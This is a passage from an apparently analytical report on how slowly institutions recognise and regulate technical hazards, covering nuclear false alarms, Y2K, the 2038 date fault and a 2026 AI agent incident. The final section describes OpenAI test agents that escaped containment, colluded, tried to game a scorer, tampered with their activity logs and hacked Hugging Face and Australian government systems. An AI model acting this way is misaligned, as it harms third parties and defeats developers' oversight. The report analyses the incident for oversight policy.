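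Robert Gates, a later defense secretary, wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report an attack. By his account, Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when Odom called again to say that other systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dates the episode to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date fits better, because that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington and PBS places the November one shortly before 9 a.m. If Gates's account is right, the doubts at the command posts took dangerously long to reach the White House.

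### What the auditors had already found

NORAD began planning new computers in the 1960s. They were due to start full service in 1976, but by the time the GAO published *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), the date had slipped to November 1981. The GAO had reported the main reasons for the delay in September 1978, fourteen months before the first big false alarm. Several Air Force offices managed the contractors separately, and in 1970 the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs had ordered NORAD to use standard military computers that were too weak for the job. NORAD's commander asked three times for the programme's managers to move to Colorado. In 1977 an Air Force review recommended putting one manager in charge of the contracts, but the office that held the contracts refused.

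Hart and Goldwater put much of the blame on purchasing law. NORAD had to buy its warning computers under the same rules as the military's payroll machines, and an upgrade typically took five to seven years. The senators wanted an exemption. The GAO found no link between those rules and either the delays or the false alarms. Its evidence is that buying the new computers took the normal 34 months, while installing them and getting them to work was taking 121 months instead of about 30. This is convincing about the delays, although the "normal" 34 months of buying took place under the rules the senators were complaining about.

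Neither explanation accounts for the alarms themselves, which the GAO traced to poor test procedures and missing checks on outgoing messages. The GAO's 1978 warnings had been about capacity and management. NORAD, however, knew that testing was hazardous and had asked for a separate computer for it, but its superiors refused for lack of funds. NORAD also estimated that its equipment sent out false data two or three times a year, but it kept no record of these incidents before June 1980, so nobody could have seen a pattern.

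A separate test centre would very probably have prevented the alarm of November 1979. Officials approved one less than two months after the alarm, instead of the usual 12 to 18, and it began work on 29 September 1980 at a cost of about 16 million dollars. After the June 1980 alarms, NORAD changed the test message so that it no longer looked like an attack, added error checks, and gave its staff a display of what they were sending. SAC had been required to alert its bomber crews at any sign of attack, but its duty officer would now usually compare NORAD's report with the direct sensor data first.

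These repairs were cheap and quick, but replacing the whole system was slow and expensive. GAO's *Attack Warning* (1989) found that after almost eight years no part of the modernisation was operational. In 1991 GAO reported that the cost would exceed the figure given to Congress by at least 360 million dollars.

### The Soviet alarm of September 1983

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve more than five missiles, and he did not trust a system that had only recently entered service. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false reports. Petrov had less information than the Americans had in 1979 and 1980, because Soviet radars could not confirm or rule out the launches until any missiles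 would have risen above the horizon, minutes later.

The timing was also worse, because three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. A 1990 American intelligence review concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger" in 1983, according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015).

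### What the near misses can prove

Brown told Carter after the November alarm that the systems had "worked as designed". Hart and Goldwater wrote that the June alarms had "in no way" brought the country close to nuclear war, since people had judged the data correctly and starting a bomber's engines falls far short of sending it to attack. Peter Huessy, a defence analyst, has argued in Warrior Maven that claims of a near miss are "greatly exaggerated". This is mostly right about the American alarms, because the sensors provided an independent check, officers used it within minutes, and no alarm reached the final conference.

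Scott Sagan, a political scientist who applied Perrow's theory of normal accidents to nuclear weapons, was less reassured. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993) he argued that the same errors could have had worse results during Soviet missile tests or a political crisis, and that officials who blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape avoided learning about the system's design. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* also attributes some of the early scepticism about the 1979 alarm to low tension at the time. US-Soviet relations were worse by June 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but the two countries were not in a military confrontation.

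A little arithmetic shows how weak the record is as evidence about the odds. Count the four American alarms that reached a threat assessment conference and the Soviet one of 1983. If each had the same chance p of leading to a launch, the chance of five harmless endings was

(1 − p)^5

If each alarm had a 10% chance of leading to a launch, a record with no launches, like the real one, would still occur 59% of the time. The chance of such a record falls below 5% only if the risk per alarm is above about 45%. Ruling out a 1% risk per alarm with 95% confidence would take 299 such alarms without a launch. The sample is also biased, because a full-scale war would have left few people to compile the list.

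Near misses show which safeguards held, which is more informative than the number of near misses. Suppose three checks stand between a false alarm and a launch, and each fails one time in ten when things are calm. If they fail independently, all three fail one time in a thousand. In a crisis, officers and presidents are more ready to believe an attack is real, so suppose each check fails half the time. All three then fail one time in eight. Even if only one alarm in a hundred comes during a crisis, that alarm accounts for more than half of the total risk. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why alarms in fairly quiet years are weak evidence about the danger, and why Petrov's alarm, the only one of the five that came at a very tense time, deserves more weight than the other four.

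The system worked in 1979 and 1980, but that cannot support the assurance Brown proposed to give the public in *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980) that there was "no chance" of an irreversible act based on ambiguous computer data. A week earlier, he had privately told Carter that the June failures weakened his confidence in the computers and that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one. He wanted to be "brutally honest internally" while making repairs with "a minimum of publicity". Such secrecy lengthens recognition lag for everyone outside the Pentagon, including most of Congress.

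The time allowed for a decision matters as much as the computers. In the autumn of 1979 Odom objected to a new option in the American war plan for launching missiles while an attack was still on its way, because he thought the warning systems were "just not good enough" (National Security Archive, 2019). A president who is prepared to wait for the first explosions would not launch because of a false alarm, even one that fooled everybody. Waiting risks losing the land-based missiles in a real attack, though American submarines at sea would survive to retaliate.

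### Human control in 2026

The nuclear powers increasingly accept that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The United States committed to this in its 2022 nuclear review, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed it in November 2024. India told a UN committee on 19 October 2026 that the decision "should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

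None of this is a binding international rule. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution calling for exclusive human control over nuclear command. No nuclear-armed state supported it, according to *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* on Pravda.ru, a Russian site relaying the South China Morning Post. On 19 November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian leaders declared that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date for it and made no arms-control commitments, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026). Two weeks later, at a meeting that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear states to ensure human control, according to The Straits Times' *UN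 conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

Even a binding promise about the launch decision would not address the hazard of 1979 and 1980. In those years, computers misinformed the people in control but did not try to launch anything. Those people recovered because they could check sensor data that had not passed through the faulty machines. The United States is now modernising its command systems, and Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that AI could improve how they process, verify and present warnings. If a model combined all the sensor data into a single assessment, an officer would still make the judgement but might have no independent data to check the assessment against.

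The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the principle into "operational safeguards". The repairs of 1980 suggest some, such as keeping direct lines from the sensors to each command post and testing software only on separate machines. Each country could adopt these on its own, which matters because countries cannot use satellites to check whether a rival's software complies with an agreement.

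## The year 2000 problem: a known fault met before its deadline

The nuclear false alarms came without notice, but programmers knew exactly when the year 2000 problem would strike. American authorities began serious work on it about four years ahead, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. It is unclear whether the repairs were worth the money, because some countries and firms that spent little also came through well.

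### Two digits for the year

Many computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year. To calculate the age of someone born in 1960, such a program subtracted 60 from the last two digits of the current year. In 1999 that gave 99 − 60 = 39, but a year later it would give 00 − 60 = −60. Depending on the rest of its code, the program might reject the record, print nonsense or stop. Lenders and insurers faced a similar problem. FindLaw's *The Year 2000, Your Bank and You* explained to bank customers that a computer could read 01-01-00 as the first day of 1900.

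Programmers adopted the two-digit year in the 1950s and 1960s because computer memory was very expensive. They expected owners to replace the programs long before 2000, according to *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. But owners often kept the old programs and built new ones around them.

Robert Bemer, an American computer scientist, warned of the fault in print in 1971 and again in 1979. The US Social Security Administration, which has to calculate benefits years ahead, started work on it in 1989. In 1993 Peter de Jager, a Canadian consultant, brought it to a wider audience with an article in the trade paper Computerworld. Most organisations still did nothing. A manager who paid for repairs in 1985 would have been paying to fix a successor's problem. Programmers also went on writing two-digit years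 long after memory had become cheap.

### The response from 1996

Congress held its first hearing on the problem in April 1996, 25 years after Bemer's first warning. If that hearing counts as the official acknowledgement, the recognition lag was far longer than Facebook's in Myanmar. A House subcommittee then began grading federal agencies in public report cards. In May 1997, only 21% of the main agencies' most important systems could handle the new century. By December 1999, 99.9% could, according to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000).

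Agencies had to find the dates before they could fix them, and many had no list of their own systems. The Defense Department did not know how many critical systems it had. Programmers then either rewrote each year with four digits or used a shortcut called windowing, in which the program assigns the century based on the two-digit year. With a pivot year of 30, for instance, it reads 29 as 2029 and 30 as 1930. Windowing was quicker, but it only postponed the fault until the pivot year. Finally, staff set the clocks forward on test machines to see how the programs behaved.

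President Clinton created a council to coordinate the work in February 1998, three months after Senator Robert Bennett had asked him to put somebody in charge. Its chairman, John Koskinen, could not order private companies to repair anything. Many companies were reluctant to discuss their progress, because a frank statement might be used against them in court. In October 1998 Congress limited companies' liability for good-faith statements about their readiness. A July 1999 law discouraged lawsuits by giving firms time to fix a fault before a customer could sue.

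Bank regulators could do more than encourage banks to prepare, and most had taken up the problem in June 1996. The FDIC, which insures American bank deposits, expected banks to have written test plans by the end of June 1998 and to have largely finished testing their own critical systems by that December. American Banker's *Year-2000 Exam Council Sets Summer Deadlines for Testing* gives 30 June 1999 as the final deadline for all testing and quotes a GAO official's complaint that the guidance was a year late.

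In October 1998 the regulators turned their advice into requirements backed by penalties (Mondaq, 1999). Mondaq's *Year 2000 Bank Examinations* reports that two months later the Federal Reserve issued a cease-and-desist order against a small bank in Tucumcari, New Mexico. The rule lag was 28 months and the enforcement lag was about two months. By comparison, the SEC took 27 months to bring its first case under the rule that Knight Capital broke.

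Power companies had both voluntary and compulsory deadlines. NERC asked utilities to have their critical systems ready by the end of June 1999, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required reactor operators to report on their readiness by 1 July. Most utilities met NERC's date. Four years later, the same voluntary system failed to keep Ohio's power lines clear of trees, a problem that had no deadline.

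Governments started later on international coordination. More than 120 countries sent delegates to a United Nations meeting in December 1998, though Koskinen recalled that about half of the delegates seemed unsure why they were there. More than 170 countries attended the next meeting, in June 1999. Between the two meetings, the UN and the World Bank set up a small office in Washington, the International Y2K Cooperation Center, to share repair methods among countries. The center (2000) reported that richer countries also gave more than 100 million dollars in direct aid and that the World Bank lent another 169 million.

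### The bill and the failures

Estimates of spending differ widely because nobody kept a common set of accounts. Most come from *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem.

| Who made the estimate | What it covers | US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Management and Budget | US federal government | 8.34 billion |
| US Commerce Department | American government and business | About 100 billion |
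| International Data Corporation, a research firm | United States | 134 billion |
| Gartner Group, a consultancy | United States | 150 to 225 billion |
| International Y2K Cooperation Center | Private organisations worldwide | 200 billion |
| International Data Corporation | World | 320 billion |
| A Newsweek journalist | World | 500 billion |

Even the Commerce Department's estimate for one country matches the threshold for a catastrophic loss. Some of this money paid for new computers that organisations would soon have bought anyway, so the fault itself cost less. The cost was still very large, and much of it resulted from the 25-year delay. The federal government did not require its suppliers to sell it date-proof products until 1997. The same rule in the 1980s would have cost little and left far less code to repair.

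The failures on and after 1 January were mostly small and brief. A ground station that processed data from American spy satellites failed and did not fully recover until 3 January. Wind-shear alerts, which warn pilots of dangerous gusts, stopped at eight American sites for about two hours. Some shops charged credit cards twice, and about 800 slot machines shut down in Delaware. In Italy, a court in Bari lost its records for 1999. The committee also lists a Ukrainian nuclear plant that lost 45% of its output, but it could not verify every incident or prove that the date change had caused each one.

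The repairs also caused some faults. Ameritech, a telephone company, updated its software for 2000 and introduced so many errors into the Milwaukee directory that the company had to partly reprint it.

The worst harm came from a hospital laboratory computer in Sheffield, England, that miscalculated the ages of pregnant women after the new year. As a result, 154 women received wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. An inquiry linked two abortions to the error. Four women classed as low-risk had babies with the condition. Nobody noticed the fault until May, because the results looked plausible.

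### Did the repairs prevent a disaster?

Koskinen argued in January 2000 that the quiet new year showed the repairs had worked (USINFO, *What Happened to Y2K?*, 2000). The Senate committee agreed that the threat had justified the spending. The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of the money was wasted. Italy's official body for the problem first met in February 1999, and much of eastern Europe did almost nothing, yet neither had more serious trouble than Australia or the United States. Small firms and schools that had ignored the problem also reopened without much difficulty. Quiggin thinks organisations should have repaired only their most critical systems in advance and fixed the others when they failed.

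His comparison is the best evidence against the spending, but it assumes that countries and firms that spent little had little of their software repaired. Many of them used software that somebody else had repaired. A company that sells an accounting program to 10,000 businesses needs to correct it only once, and each customer then installs the update. Several failures in January 2000 fit this explanation, because they hit customers who had not installed an available update. The double charges came from shops that had skipped a free update, and a small trucking firm in Portland lost access to its accounts for the same reason. A common supplier can also spread a fault to its customers, as CrowdStrike did in 2024.

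Late repairs also explain part of the gap. In 1996 experts expected repairs to cost one or two dollars per line of code, and more as programmers became scarce. Instead, automated tools cut the price to a few cents, according to the International Y2K Cooperation Center. The center's spending index, which adjusts for the number of automated systems in a country, runs from 318 dollars in Sweden to 2 dollars in Bulgaria, a ratio of 159 to 1. A fiftyfold fall in price, from 1.50 dollars to three cents a line, could account for much of that ratio, though not all. The Senate committee also found that some countries turned computer clocks back, which postponed the problem without repairing anything.

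Quiggin replies that if countries could rely on others' work, Australia should have done so too. That is a fair criticism of Australia, but somebody had to pay for the first repairs and develop the tools. Fixing faults after they occur also works only when there are few of them. If most large organisations had waited, their payroll, billing and benefit systems would have failed within the same few weeks, and there would not have been enough programmers to repair them all quickly.

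Quiggin also pointed out that Gartner expected 35% of the failures to occur during 1999, as organisations began using dates in 2000. Since no critical system was reported to have failed that year, he put the best estimate for 2000 at zero, even without further repairs. That goes too far. If failures are independent and the expected number for 1999 is three, the chance of seeing none is

e^(−3) ≈ 0.05

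The remaining 65% of failures would then come to 3 × 65/35, or about 5.6, in 2000. A clean 1999 was therefore good evidence against dozens of critical failures, but not against a handful. That record also came from systems that had already had years of repair work.

His case is stronger for embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, pumps and power stations, which inspired the most frightening predictions. In late 1998 and early 1999 experts expected 2 to 3% of them to fail. Tests late in 1999 suggested a rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. Many of the chips that mishandled the date only displayed it wrongly while the equipment kept running. Much of the money spent on checking such equipment was probably wasted, although most organisations had to commit it before those test results were available.

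The repairs probably prevented serious disruption to payments, payrolls and public benefits, where calculations depend on dates and large organisations had written much of the code themselves. They probably did little to prevent the blackouts and stopped lifts that the public feared. Nobody knows how much money was wasted, because governments hardly tried to find out. Twenty-five years later, Quiggin found almost no serious research on the costs and benefits (*Y2K*).

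### Conditions for timely action

The five questions from the start of the report give an odd result here, because the lag was very long but the rules still arrived in time. The harm could not start before a known date, so a regulator could acknowledge the hazard 25 years late and still prevent the damage.

The fixed date also prevented organisations from postponing the work indefinitely. Donna Tanoue (1999), speaking for the FDIC in *Status of Year 2000 Progress in the Banking and Financial Services Sector*, called it an "uncompromising deadline". Australia's Treasury noted that firms could plan for the problem because, unlike most economic shocks, it had a known date (The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*). But a deadline decades away motivates nobody, as the years after 1971 show, and this one became useful only when it fell within the working lives of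 the people in charge.

Ordinary managers could also understand the fault without a theory and check for it. A technician could set a test machine's clock to just before midnight on 31 December 1999 and see what happened. Officials could report progress as a percentage and embarrass those who fell behind. Experts made their worst errors about embedded chips, which were hard to find and test. Before 2008, nobody could run a similar test on the sellers of credit default swaps.

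Most owners of faulty systems would have borne a large share of the loss themselves. A bank that could not calculate interest would have lost customers, and a manager whose programme stopped would have had to answer for it. Anne Reed, the Agriculture Department's chief information officer, said that managers acted once they understood this (Nextgov, *Lessons learned*, 2000). Facebook had much less reason to act in Myanmar, because others suffered the harm. The same incentive encouraged overspending in 1999, because managers risked a lawsuit if they did too little but could credit the repairs for the quiet new year if they did too much.

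In 2000 the Office of Management and Budget told the GAO that the year 2000 problem, which was finite and had a fixed deadline, was much simpler than computer security, where the threat keeps changing. The GAO agreed that the case was unique but thought that other problems would also benefit from strong central leadership. Leadership probably helped, but Koskinen's council had an easier job than an official who has to persuade companies to prepare for an attack on an unknown date.

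### The date fault of 2038

Many computers descended from the Unix operating system count time in seconds from the start of 1970. Older versions store the count as a signed 32-bit number, which cannot exceed

2^31 − 1 = 2,147,483,647

The count will reach that limit at 03:14:07 UTC on 19 January 2038. One second later it will wrap round to a large negative number, and an affected machine will read the date as 13 December 1901. Some programs have already hit the fault. In May 2006 the web server AOLserver began to crash because its users had set timeouts a billion seconds ahead, past the 2038 limit.

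The Senate committee did not expect widespread problems in 2038. It reasoned that the two-digit year had been a common programming habit, whereas the 2038 fault was limited to particular systems, and that the scare over 2000 had made engineers alert to dates. This forecast has largely held for ordinary computers. Most now use a 64-bit count, which will last for billions of years, and the Linux kernel has supported it on 32-bit machines since 2020. But 32-bit dates can remain in old file formats and databases, and in routers, industrial controllers and other equipment that nobody regularly updates.

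The 2038 fault has a fixed date, so an engineer can test for it by moving a device's clock forward, but only if the owner knows the device has a clock. Owners of sealed controllers often don't know, which was also the difficulty with embedded chips in 1999. The failure rate may be higher than the previous 0.001%, because many of today's devices run full operating systems that depend on the date for security checks and schedules.

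The owners' incentives are weaker this time. Whoever owns a pump or a meter in 2038 will bear the loss, but its manufacturer may have sold it 15 years earlier and since stopped supporting it or gone out of business. American bank regulators began work three and a half years before their deadline. Starting equally early for 2038 would mean the middle of 2034, which would be too late for much industrial equipment. A controller that a utility installs in 2026 and plans to use for 15 years will still be running in 2041, so the cheapest time to require a 64-bit clock is when the utility buys it.

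## AI agents: the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets shared by developers around the world. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI had no fixed deadline, unlike the programmers who prepared for 2000, but its staff had seen warning signs since late May, about six weeks before the intrusion. No law required the company to report those signs, and no public authority could have stopped the tests in time.

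### From the first warnings to the reports

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. To see their full ability, it left off most of the safeguards used in its customers' versions and relied on an isolated environment to contain the models. OpenAI (2026) said that the more capable of the two models involved was a research prototype it had never meant to release. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to the other, a commercial model called GPT-5.6 Sol.

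Three outside investigators examined the intrusion: Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research and two people from METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models. In their full account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Most seem to have been trying to learn how OpenAI's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat on tasks they could not solve. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they gained nothing, because the scorer did not make the check they were trying to defeat.

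The last column of the table follows a separate incident, in which an OpenAI agent gained access to Australian government data.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's tests and Hugging Face | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for others | |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | |
| June | | An agent gains access to government data |
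| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff let the test continue | |
| 4–5 July | Agents overload an internal service, and the security team begins repairs | |
| 8 July | Testing resumes, and so do the messages | |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests and identify its own agents as the attackers | |
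| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part | |
| August | | OpenAI learns of the access |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports | |
| Mid-September | | OpenAI tells the government |

No one at OpenAI connected the early signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff investigated the 27 June alert and decided the test did not need to stop. Repairs in early July happened to erase the agents' messages, but the people leading them did not know what their colleagues had seen in May.

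Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, that it did not know which model was responsible, and that it had informed law enforcement. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI found out that its own agents were the attackers when it contacted Hugging Face. For about four days, then, the authorities had a report of an unknown attacker while OpenAI had not connected its agents to the attack.

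Nobody died, and the known damage was far below either threshold for a catastrophe. The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied some private data. The company found no sign that they had altered the public models and datasets. Tampering would have been far more serious, because a corrupted file could have reached everyone who downloaded it, as CrowdStrike's faulty update did in 2024.

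The Australian incident involved Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, and three other systems. *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents* (UA.News, citing the Guardian) reports that OpenAI learned of the access in August but did not tell the government until mid-September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the privacy consequences minor and said the agent did not appear to have obtained citizens' personal data.

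That delay is harder to excuse than the one in July. OpenAI told Hugging Face within about a day of making the connection, and on 28 July it said it would keep notifying the owners of other affected services directly. The Australian government then waited at least two weeks, and possibly six, for OpenAI to notify it. OpenAI may have needed some of that time to work out what the agent had done, but it could have sent a short warning first.

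### Which duties applied

California had the most specific law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. The California Governor's Office promised "commonsense guardrails" that would not hold back innovation (*Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish their safety procedures and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

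The statute defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition mainly covers deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, to escape controls. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than a billion dollars in damage. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the emergency office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face intrusion "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. His reading is defensible. Nobody was hurt, and although some agents tampered with records of their own activity, Greenblatt writes that they only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

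No federal law required an AI developer to report such an incident, stop its tests or open them to inspection. Listed companies must tell investors about serious cyberattacks, but neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face was listed. Criminal law punishes people who intentionally break into computers, so it is hard to apply when no person directed the break-in. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition regulator, could have asked a court for an injunction, but the agents attacked Hugging Face only three days after testing resumed.

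The European Union's AI Act came closest to covering the case. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code that OpenAI signed gives developers five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI notified the European authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the research institute GovAI. But the European Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, after the intrusion. The act also exempts research and testing before a model's release, so it is debatable how far the duties covered OpenAI's prototype.

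Australia had no law requiring AI developers to report incidents. Its data-breach law requires organisations to notify the privacy regulator and the people affected when a loss of personal data is likely to cause serious harm. That duty fell on Services Australia, which could not report an intrusion it did not know about. Such laws are written for cases where the victim finds out first. Here the company responsible for the intruder knew about the intrusion but had no comparable duty to report it.

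| Jurisdiction | Duty to report | Duty to test | Power to order a halt in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days; officials judged that this one did not qualify | Developers assess their own models, with no outside audit | None |
| United States, federal | None specific to AI | None | No direct power; the FTC could have gone to court |
| European Union | Serious incidents, without undue delay | Developers test their own models | None until 2 August, and after that only over models on the European market |
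| Australia | None on developers; data-breach law bound the victim | None | None |

### The case that no statute would have helped

On one view, the models' behaviour and OpenAI's weak containment caused the intrusion, and legislators could not have fixed either. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the intrusion was as much a failure of alignment, which means getting a model to pursue what its developers intend, as of security. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded the prototype for cheating during training, which may have taught it to cheat again. The agents also rarely gave up, even when a sensible agent would have said that it was stuck. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

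The agents escaped through previously unknown software flaws. A regulator would have been no more likely to find those flaws than to find the race condition that silenced the alarms in Ohio.

Reporting might also have been too slow. If the alert of 27 June had counted as an incident, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, the day after the agents attacked Hugging Face. A report on the messages staff saw in late May would have been due by the middle of June, about four weeks before the attack. But it would have gone to an emergency office with no power to halt a test, and staff who did not see the messages' significance would probably have written a reassuring report.

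New safeguards can also obstruct the people they are meant to protect. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used a freely downloadable model on its own machines. A law that required stricter filters without an exception for defenders would make the problem worse.

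### The case for reporting and inspection

OpenAI's admissions are the best evidence for the opposite view. Before the incident, it already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags signs of misconduct. It ran this on many of its training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. It also found that the instructions and software it gives ordinary ChatGPT users can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during this test.

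Both estimates are the company's own, and it improved the monitor with hindsight, so they may overstate how well the monitor works. Still, a rule requiring monitors on every test of a capable agent would have been practical. An inspector can check whether a monitor is running without understanding the model, just as an inspector in Ohio could have seen the overgrown trees. OpenAI adopted such a rule for itself after the intrusion. It also conceded in its August summary that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The technical report that Axios quotes has "could" instead of "should".

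California's legislature had already passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required yearly outside audits and a means of shutting models down. Eight of the state's members of Congress opposed the bill, calling its concerns "hypothetical", and Newsom vetoed it. Its author, state senator Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the intrusion. He was running for Congress when he said so, but his argument about the audits is reasonable, because an auditor could have asked which tests ran without monitors. The shutdown requirement would have added little, because OpenAI could always stop its tests. It began to do so on 19 July, the day an alert prompted a proper investigation, but it lacked clear rules about who had to stop a test and on what evidence. Under its new procedure, staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within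 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

The outside investigators could not settle the argument because OpenAI had excluded it from their work. They spent six days on its premises and agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how it had responded. OpenAI limited them to events from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warnings of May. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a shorter period, 7 to 13 July, which supplied nearly all of METR's evidence.

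OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report, though METR says nothing else important was removed without a note in the text. METR accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledged that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of its drafting and editing decisions. This admission makes its findings more credible, but it also strengthens the case for investigators who don't need an invitation. The FAA similarly relied on Boeing to describe how MCAS behaved.

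METR has since counted 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. GovAI recommends that governments require developers to report near misses, and that the reporting rules cover incidents during training, testing and internal use, which is where the Hugging Face intrusion began.

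Reporting alone probably would not have protected Hugging Face, but monitors checked by someone outside the company probably would have prevented the intrusion or cut it short. Reporting would have helped more in Australia. Under a 72-hour deadline like the one New York's law will impose on developers from January 2027, the Australian government would have heard by early September at the latest, and possibly a month earlier.

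### Why the attack ended, and the pauses that followed

The attack on Hugging Face subsided partly because many of the agents stopped running early on 12 July. METR does not know why so many stopped at once. Hugging Face's security team was also detecting the intruders and shutting them out. Other agents kept running inside OpenAI's research systems until 19 July. The harm was also limited because the agents were seeking a test score and had little use for anything else they found. A few refused to take part when they saw what the others were doing. No public rule imposed these limits, and at least some were luck.

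After the intrusion, OpenAI deactivated the prototype and restricted access to it. The company also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold while staff tested the new controls, and the release of its next model, Astra, was late. OpenAI acknowledged significant costs and delays to its research.

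The pauses show that a developer can stop dangerous work quickly without a law. But OpenAI decided what to stop and when to resume, without needing anyone else's agreement. Facebook's measures in Myanmar in 2018 had the same weakness. A pause at one company also doesn't stop dangerous work at others. According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed in the weeks after the intrusion that their models had hacked real systems during testing.

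### What governments did by December 2026

State prosecutors reacted first. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, other states asked the company to preserve documents, and California's attorney general opened an investigation. Members of Congress also demanded records, with little success.

The FTC began an inquiry in the summer and confirmed it on 30 September. In mid-October it sent legal demands for documents to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports that each demand was more than 50 pages long and that the agency also planned to question executives under oath. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had suggested that developers should be liable when agents they assign to hacking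 tests cause harm.

The FTC did not need a new law to investigate, which removed one source of delay. But its main tool is a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, which it enforces after the event. Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer in these events, so the agency may find it easier to challenge what the companies promised about safety than to punish the intrusion itself.

The confirmation came the day after the White House took a gentler approach (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). On 29 September, leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, promising internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to oversee the work. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*). By early December the companies had agreed to appoint the auditors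 by the end of the year and convene the committee by 31 January 2027 (iDNES.cz, *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*). The accord is as unenforceable as NERC's standards were before 2005, but it could still be useful if the auditors can see tests in progress and publish what they find.

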